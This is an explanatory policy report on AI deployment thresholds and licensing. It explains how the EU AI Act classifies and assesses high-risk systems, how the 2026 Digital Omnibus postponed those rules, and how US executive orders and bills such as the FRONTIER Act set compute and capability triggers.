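# Capability thresholds and licensing for AI deployment in the EU AI Act and US policy

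## What a deployment threshold is and what a license adds

A deployment threshold is a criterion in a law or policy for which artificial intelligence (AI) systems a government will control when a company wants to release them. A company can release a system below the threshold like any other software. If the system is above the threshold, the company must meet additional requirements, such as publishing a report, running a test, undergoing an outside audit, or sometimes getting official permission. A license is official permission that the company must have to release the system legally, and that the authority can refuse or revoke.

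The European Union has a single AI statute, the AI Act, which it published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, and will take full effect in August 2028. The United States instead has state laws, executive orders and a growing number of bills in Congress, at least one of which would require AI companies to apply for permits.

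### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

An AI model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a product or service that uses one or more models. The same language model can be part of a chatbot, a coding tool and a program that ranks job applicants. The definitions in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act include "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

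Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer is an organization or person using a system in a professional capacity. If a software firm sells the applicant-ranking program and a supermarket chain uses it to hire, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

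In its widest sense, deployment covers both release to the public or selected customers and use inside the developer's own company. American bills usually use "deploy" more narrowly, to mean release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, defines deploying as making a model available to a third party and treats a developer's internal use as a separate matter.

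Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large values. The count measures the amount of work rather than speed. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

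"Frontier model" is a looser term for the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that it is not a synonym for similar legal categories, such as the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities). The FRONTIER Act would cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP, while the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, so a model at 5 × 10²⁵ would meet the EU's threshold but not the Act's.

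### The trigger and the condition

Rules of this kind have a trigger, which determines who or what the rule covers, and a condition, which determines what the covered party must do before or after release. Much of the argument about AI thresholds would be clearer if people kept the two separate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) does so, calling them "trigger" and "substance".

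Policies and proposals have attached different duties to the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, used it to decide which companies had to notify the government before development and report their safety test results, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, attached a written safety plan and a duty of reasonable care to it, and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million to the threshold. *Certified Safe* (2024), a blueprint for a federal AI regulator, attached a full approval process. Someone who objects to "the 10²⁶ threshold" may dislike the number, the use of compute as the measure, or the duties it triggers, and changing the number addresses only the first objection.

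Four triggers recur. The most intuitive is intended use, where the rule covers a product because of what people will do with it. The EU's list of high-risk uses works this way. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would likewise have covered AI decisions that materially affect someone's access to employment or to services such as banking and health care. Its scope was unclear. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to complete an impact assessment, because an algorithm "decides" who sees the post.

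A training-compute threshold applies regardless of how a model is used. The EU's threshold covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, whether customers use it to write poems or run power stations.

A trigger based on developer size depends on the firm rather than the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

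Measured capability comes closest to what governments worry about. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, shown in tests, at which extra duties or limits begin. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the current American example. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

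The choice among these depends partly on when each one becomes available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can get capability test results only once the model exists and can learn its wider impact only after release. A government that wants to license training runs therefore has to use something the developer knows in advance, such as planned compute or last year's spending, rather than test results.

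Outsiders also have to be able to check whether a threshold has been met. They can rerun a capability test, whereas checking a compute figure may mean monitoring the developer's computers. The same report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, to show that such a rule may fail because hardly any companies conclude that it applies to them.

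### Regulating a model, a system or a developer

The duties can attach to something other than the thing that triggered them, so a further choice is what to regulate.

Rules about a model concern the network and its properties. Rules about a system cover everything built around the model, including the tools it can call, the filters in front of it, and the computing power it runs on. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that a growing share of both capability and risk comes from these surroundings. Rules about a developer cover conduct that isn't tied to a particular product, such as how well the firm vets its staff or guards its algorithmic secrets.

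Ball and Ramakrishnan liken frontier AI firms to banks rather than drug manufacturers. US drug law primarily regulates individual products, which makes sense because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does next. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so US law regulates the bank itself.

The analogy weakens once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model, and the original firm, however well managed, no longer controls what happens to it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists open-weight models among the limits of governance aimed at organizations, along with the danger that firms will treat compliance as paperwork.

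Mixed designs are common. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a model above the compute threshold. Its revenue and AI spending determine how heavy its duties are. Some duties concern the company's governance and others a particular release.

### From disclosure to permission

Two questions sort the possible conditions better than their names do: who has to prove something, and what happens if officials never respond.

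Disclosure is the least demanding requirement, since the developer publishes information and goes ahead without waiting for a decision. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of co-sponsor Lori Trahan, describes a requirement that every frontier developer publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments before or when deploying it. The developer does not have to prove to anyone that the model is safe, and official silence has no legal effect because no decision is pending.

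Self-assessment adds a standard to meet. The provider checks its own product against the law's requirements and is responsible for the result. The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems takes this form in some cases. The provider formally carries the burden of proof, but it is also the first to judge whether it has met that burden. The product can stay on sale unless an authority later inspects it and objects.

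With an outside audit, the developer has to satisfy a third party. In the EU, that can be a "notified body", an organization that national authorities designate to assess products. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, with neither side holding a financial interest in the other. A slow auditor delays the product if the law requires a certificate before sale, but not if the law only requires a yearly audit.

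Under a power to block, a developer can release a model unless the government decides to stop it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. These rules favor the developer, but less so in court, where a judge could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

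Senate negotiators are also working on a power to block AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft that would let a company challenge the government's decision in federal court, but the senators have not published any text. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration has already required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

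A license reverses the default. The model stays off the market until the applicant persuades the authority to approve it, unless the statute treats a missed deadline as approval. This matters most when the agency is short of staff or expertise, because a backlog then keeps harmless models waiting instead of leaving dangerous ones on sale, as it would under a blocking power.

Some arrangements resemble licenses but do not make government approval a condition of release. Executive Order 14409 invites companies to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before it goes to other trusted partners, but participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing program, with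 a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would have to take part in the testing and provide information, but they would not need a favorable result to release the system.

### Licensing a company and licensing a release

A licensing scheme can cover individual releases, companies, or both. In *Certified Safe*, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee each model above the compute line through development and deployment, and the developer would need certification for that model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in 2026, leans toward licensing companies. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials allowing companies to work on advanced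 AI at all. The sponsors' summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also calls for processes to review individual models.

Licensing each release lets officials review the evidence about a particular model before anyone can use it. They must also decide what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly retrain and combine existing models and give them new tools. Licensing the company instead avoids that question and can cover security and internal use between releases. But officials may never examine a given model before its release, and entry requirements can protect established firms from new competitors.

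A bill can use the word "license" without requiring AI developers to get one. The FRONTIER Act would license the independent organizations that assess the largest developers, but the developers themselves would not need a license.

The table sorts the main instruments by what brings a product or company into scope and what it then owes.

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
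| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; rules apply from December 2027 | Intended use | Conformity assessment before sale |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Law | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked 2025 | Compute | Reports to government |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Compute and training cost | Safety plan, duty of care |
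| S. 2938 (2025) | Bill | Compute | Compulsory federal testing |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Law | Compute and developer size | Disclosure, incident reports |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | In effect | Measured cyber capability | Voluntary government access before wider release |
| Suspension of an Anthropic model (2026) | Executive action | One model's cyber capability | Block |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Bill | Compute and developer size | Disclosure, audit, power to block |
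| Senate draft (2026) | Unpublished | Most advanced capabilities | Duty of care, power to block |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Bill | Capability; regulator defines "advanced" AI | Ban on superintelligence, permits for advanced AI |

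## How the EU AI Act decides that a use is high-risk

The EU AI Act's high-risk classification is a threshold based on intended use. A provider compares its system's purpose with two lists in the Act's annexes. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. Either list can make a system high-risk. The rules are in Article 6. The consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* includes the July 2026 amendments, which postponed the rules to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

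"Intended purpose" means the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Market surveillance authorities supervise the classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* is the fullest guide to applying Article 6. The Commission published it on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December,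 the May draft appears to be the latest version.

### AI in products that already need safety checks

The laws in Annex I cover physical products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain older EU product laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the safety rules before sale. The AI Act therefore relies on the older laws to pick out the more dangerous products. A product that needs the outside check only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference, does not meet the second condition.

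The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever the provider intended. AI that only adds convenience, helps the user or improves performance does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, but it would qualify if a malfunction could injure passengers. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, lists some of the Commission's examples of safety components, including gas monitoring, collision detection and lane assistance. A feature that plays music in a toy is among the examples that do not qualify.

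The consequences of high-risk status depend on which section of Annex I covers the product. For products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. For those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply, and the requirements must come through each sector's own legislation. The amending regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B. A safety component in a factory robot can therefore still be high-risk, but its provider's duties will come mainly from machinery law.

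### Eight areas of sensitive use

Article 6(2) covers systems that are high-risk because of the decisions or activities they support, whether or not they are part of a physical product. Annex III names eight areas and lists particular uses within each. The table gives one example per area.

| Area in Annex III | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognizing people's emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the water supply |
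| Education and vocational training | Determining who gets into a university |
| Employment and management of workers | Selecting job applicants |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Influencing the outcome of an election |

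The list is exhaustive, so working in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. A program that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, but one that only evaluates companies' accounts is not, even if both run on the same model. The European Commission also gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering to meet its own legal obligations. That system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading, because the firm is not acting on behalf of the police.

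High-risk status does not ban a use, but data-protection law or national law may still forbid it. Putting a human in charge of the final decision does not exempt a system from the category, because the Commission treats human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. This exemption does not apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product-safety route.

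The provider does not have to estimate the size of the risk. It has to show that the system's task meets at least one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents or sorting university applications by the level of study. Scoring or ranking the applications would go too far, and so would labeling them "useful" or "less useful".
- The system improves the result of work that a person has already completed. Polishing a text somebody has drafted qualifies. Checking a person's decision and producing a substantially different one does not.
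- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading. The person must have finished the assessment first, and the system must not replace or influence it without proper human review.
- The system prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. It might find the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim, but recommending how to decide that claim would be more than preparation.

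The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also treats a whole set of connected modules as high-risk if together they materially influence a decision about someone, even if one of them would be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

An Annex III system that profiles people cannot use the exemption and is always high-risk, however minor its task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behavior. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule applies only to systems whose use is already on the Annex III list, so a film recommendation service can profile its customers without being high-risk.

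A provider could easily lose the exemption through profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI during recruitment to find departures from its usual hiring decisions, which might fit the third condition. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk even though it doesn't profile the applicants.

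A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, and give the document to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments simplified the registration form but kept the duty to register. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) describes this duty as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Without the register, an authority might not know that an exempt system existed. But the provider still makes the first decision about whether the exemption applies, and no official has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

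### One language model in three products

Suppose a company builds three products on the same language model. The first ranks job applicants, the second reformats their application files, and the third is a general chatbot.

The ranking product is high-risk. Annex III lists recruitment and selection, and ranking is more than a procedural or preparatory task. If the product ranks people by their likely job performance, it is also profiling them, which rules out the exemption in any case. The product is still high-risk if a hiring manager makes the final choice. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise warns employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes that decision.

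The reformatting product can probably use the exemption if it only converts résumés to a common layout, puts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The Commission accepts tasks like these for visa files, as long as the system does not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, or suggest what to do next. The same reasoning should apply to job applications. But if the company adds a feature that puts the strongest résumés at the top, the product becomes high-risk. The product could also lose the exemption if the company sells both products as a package and the reformatted files feed into the ranking.

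General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses and its instructions, contracts and marketing are all consistent with that exclusion. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show a manager screening job applicants with the chatbot. This is a strict reading, since it makes an all-purpose chatbot high-risk by default, but a provider could take the chatbot out of the category by rewriting its documents, without changing the model.

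An employer might then ignore the exclusion and rank applicants with the chatbot anyway. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The original company normally has to help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. The employer could therefore have all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfill them. It is less clear whether one recruiter who pastes a few résumés into a chatbot has changed its intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

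None of the classifications in this example involved measuring the model's abilities. All three products use the same weights, and a much weaker or stronger model would lead to the same classifications. Capabilities are considered only for the chatbot, where the Commission looks at whether high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. This judgment about likely uses involves no test, score or minimum level of performance.

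### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission can amend Annex III through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself under powers in the statute. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the change.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives two conditions for adding a use. It must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. A ninth area would therefore need new legislation. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

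The Commission must weigh eleven criteria. Some concern the system itself, including its intended purpose, the data it processes, how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it. Others concern how widely people use it, what harm it has already caused or raised serious concerns about, and how severe and widespread the harm could become. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether existing EU law offers effective redress or prevention.

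The remaining three criteria are about the position of the people affected. The first is how much they depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out. The second is whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the organization using the system. The third is how easy the outcome is to correct or reverse, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

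The Commission may also add or modify conditions of the exemption if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk, but it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. The Act provides for a yearly review of the Annex III list.

### Objections to classifying by use

One objection is that a list of uses misses dangerous general abilities. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network does not make a chatbot high-risk, because neither activity is a listed use and the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Adding entries under Article 7 would do little to fix this, because each new entry must also describe an intended use in one of the eight areas.

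The EU's lawmakers partly accepted this point. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk. According to the European Parliament, Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which has its own threshold. Lawmakers also moved away from a pure intended-use test in a ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. A provider can break it without intending this use if the system's capabilities or design make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards are inadequate. Lawmakers could have written the high-risk rules similarly, but classification would then have depended much more on technical evidence.

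The opposite objection is that the list covers trivial tools. A small statistical program that scores applicants on a few facts can be high-risk, even though one of the world's most capable models is exempt when it reformats their files. Lawmakers acknowledged a version of this problem in 2026, when they wrote that the old definition of "safety component" risked extending the high-risk category further than the Act's approach justified. They fixed the problem for physical products but did not change the uses in Annex III.

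The reply is that harm to people's rights depends mostly on the context. An applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the job whether a crude program or an advanced model made the decision. The crude program may well make more mistakes, but a threshold based on high capability would not cover it. The applicant usually can't opt out and may never find out what went wrong. The Article 7 criteria on dependence, power and reversibility address these circumstances, which a test of the model's abilities would not reveal.

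This answer seems good for hiring, credit and public benefits, where the organization using the system has power over the person it evaluates. It is much weaker for weapons and cyberattacks, where the harm comes from someone who ignores the provider's instructions, so a regulator learns very little about the danger from reading those instructions. It also doesn't settle how much checking a very simple hiring tool needs. Because profiling rules out the exemption, a provider whose program makes even a basic prediction about each applicant cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the program has little influence on the decision.

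## What a high-risk system must pass before it reaches the EU market

A provider that has classified its system as high-risk must show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act before putting it on the market. The program that ranks job applicants is a good example because most uses in Annex III take the same route. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the requirements as they stand after the July 2026 changes.

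### What the provider has to build and document

The provider starts with risk management. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. One risk for the ranking program is that it scores women or older applicants lower for reasons unrelated to the job. The provider should remove such a risk through design as far as technically feasible, control what it can't remove, and give customers the information they need to handle the rest. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify how small it must be.

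The provider must also test the system before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. It might decide that the top half of the program's ranking must include 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would shortlist. The provider chooses both the metric and the threshold, but they must suit the system's intended purpose.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where customers will use the system, so a program trained only on job applications to American software firms would be a poor fit for a Portuguese supermarket chain. The provider has to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, which is difficult without knowing details such as applicants' ethnicity or health. Article 4a therefore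 lets providers process such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not work, and they must delete it afterwards.

The other requirements concern how people use and supervise the system. It must log events automatically so that someone can later trace what happened. The instructions for the employer must state how accurate it is, what could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The person overseeing it must be able to override its output and stop it, and must be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

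Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider collects the evidence in a technical file, which it must complete before the sale and keep up to date. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, with clear responsibilities for managers and staff. It must keep these documents available to the authorities for ten years.

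### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The provider of the ranking program does the conformity assessment itself, checking the system against these requirements. Article 43 prescribes "internal control", a procedure in which a notified body has no role, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. These areas cover hiring and credit scoring, but also programs that help the police evaluate evidence or help officials examine asylum applications.

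Biometrics is the exception, covering remote identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. A provider of such a system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonized standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine the technical file and the quality management system.

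| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III, all areas except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where the outside procedure applies | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
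| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law designates |

For physical products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment the product must already undergo. Only products subject to third-party assessment can be high-risk through this route, but some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check by a notified body if they follow harmonized standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI. To use it, they must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. If a system falls under both annexes, the product's procedure applies.

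A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not sell them consulting services. It needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant AI systems and data. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also check the AI requirements if national authorities have verified their independence and competence. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

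After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Software can carry the mark digitally. If the system is on the Annex III list, the provider also registers it in the EU database. Providers register police, migration and border-control systems in a non-public section of the database, and critical infrastructure systems in national registers. The ranking program can then go on sale without any public official having had to read its technical file.

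### The missing standards

Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" don't tell a provider exactly what it must do. EU product law usually deals with this through harmonized standards, which European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements they cover. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. An authority can still act against a system that follows a standard, for example because the standard itself has shortcomings.

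The standards for high-risk AI are late. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organizations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management, which covers how an AI provider organizes its work. Providers are still waiting for the standards that would explain what representative data or adequate accuracy means for their products.

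Without standards, the company selling the ranking program could still assess itself, but it would have to interpret the requirements alone, and the authorities might later disagree. Biometrics companies would lose the option of assessing themselves, so they would all have to go to a notified body at the same time.

The Commission can adopt common specifications instead if the standards are late or do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Providers that do not follow these specifications must show that their own solution is at least as good. According to the 2026 regulation, the common specifications were also delayed.

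### After the system is on sale

The provider must monitor how the system performs in use and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring program could count. A provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the ranking program keeps learning from its customers' decisions, changes that the provider described in the technical file beforehand are not substantial modifications. A customer that substantially modifies the program takes on the provider's duties.

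National market surveillance authorities can investigate any system they have sufficient reason to think poses a risk. If they find a breach, they can give the company up to 15 working days to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for the system's documentation and, if that is not enough, for a technical test.

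The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is usually the sole supervisor when one company or corporate group has developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. Under the 2026 regulation, the office can enter business premises and order a company to provide access to its system. To force compliance, it can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

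Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated law, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 regulation extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. For most breaches, a startup with €5 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €150,000, and a company with €2 billion at most €60 million.

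### What the customer has to assess

The provider can't know exactly how each customer will use its system, so Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

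This duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranks job applicants with the program would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same program would not. This difference is hard to justify from the applicant's point of view, since being unfairly rejected by a supermarket is just as bad.

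The supermarket must still tell applicants that it is using the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform employees and their representatives if it uses high-risk AI in the workplace. Rejected applicants can complain to a market surveillance authority and, according to Eduverse, obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on an Annex III system.

Deployers must send the results of a fundamental-rights assessment to the market surveillance authority, but do not have to wait for its approval. The 2026 regulation also lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law already requires.

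### Why the EU postponed the rules

These rules were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. (An "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once.) Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026 but took longer because they disagreed about the Annex I products.

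Sources differ on when the EU adopted the regulation. The date is May 29 in the European Parliament's briefing, but according to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on June 16 and the Council made its decision on June 29. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on July 8, and the Official Journal published it on July 24. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

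The new date for Annex III systems is December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. For products in Annex I, it is August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months. According to the regulation's preamble, the delays were needed mainly because the standards, national authorities, and conformity assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where appropriate. These estimates predate the Act's final text and do not include the cost of interpreting the requirements without standards.

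Besides changing dates, the Omnibus lets small mid-caps use a simplified technical file. It also allows the Commission to limit an AI Act requirement that overlaps with a product-safety law if that law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt rules on this by August 2, 2027. The Omnibus hardly changed Articles 8 to 15.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. In Raposo's view, the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not fix that. Companies seem happy to have the extra time anyway. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports a favorable reaction from banks, whose credit-scoring systems are on the Annex III list.

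The case for the delay is strong. Had the rules applied in August 2026, providers would have had to meet vague requirements without standards, and in some countries they would have had no functioning authority to ask. Conscientious companies would probably have spent the most on lawyers and consultants, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared. But the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The standards have already missed two deadlines, so the same problem could easily return in late 2027.

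The delay also gave companies 16 more months to bring exempt systems to market, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that selling one unit in time exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could sell its first copy of the ranking program in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless, but private employers' systems have no final deadline. Many AI products change too often to keep the exemption for long, though it is unclear how large an update would count as a significant design change.

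### How close this comes to a license

For most Annex III systems, the provider itself decides whether the system complies. This procedure is not a license, because no authority has to approve the system first. A company could make a false declaration, deliberately or by mistake, and the first sign of a problem might be a complaint from an applicant the system rejected.

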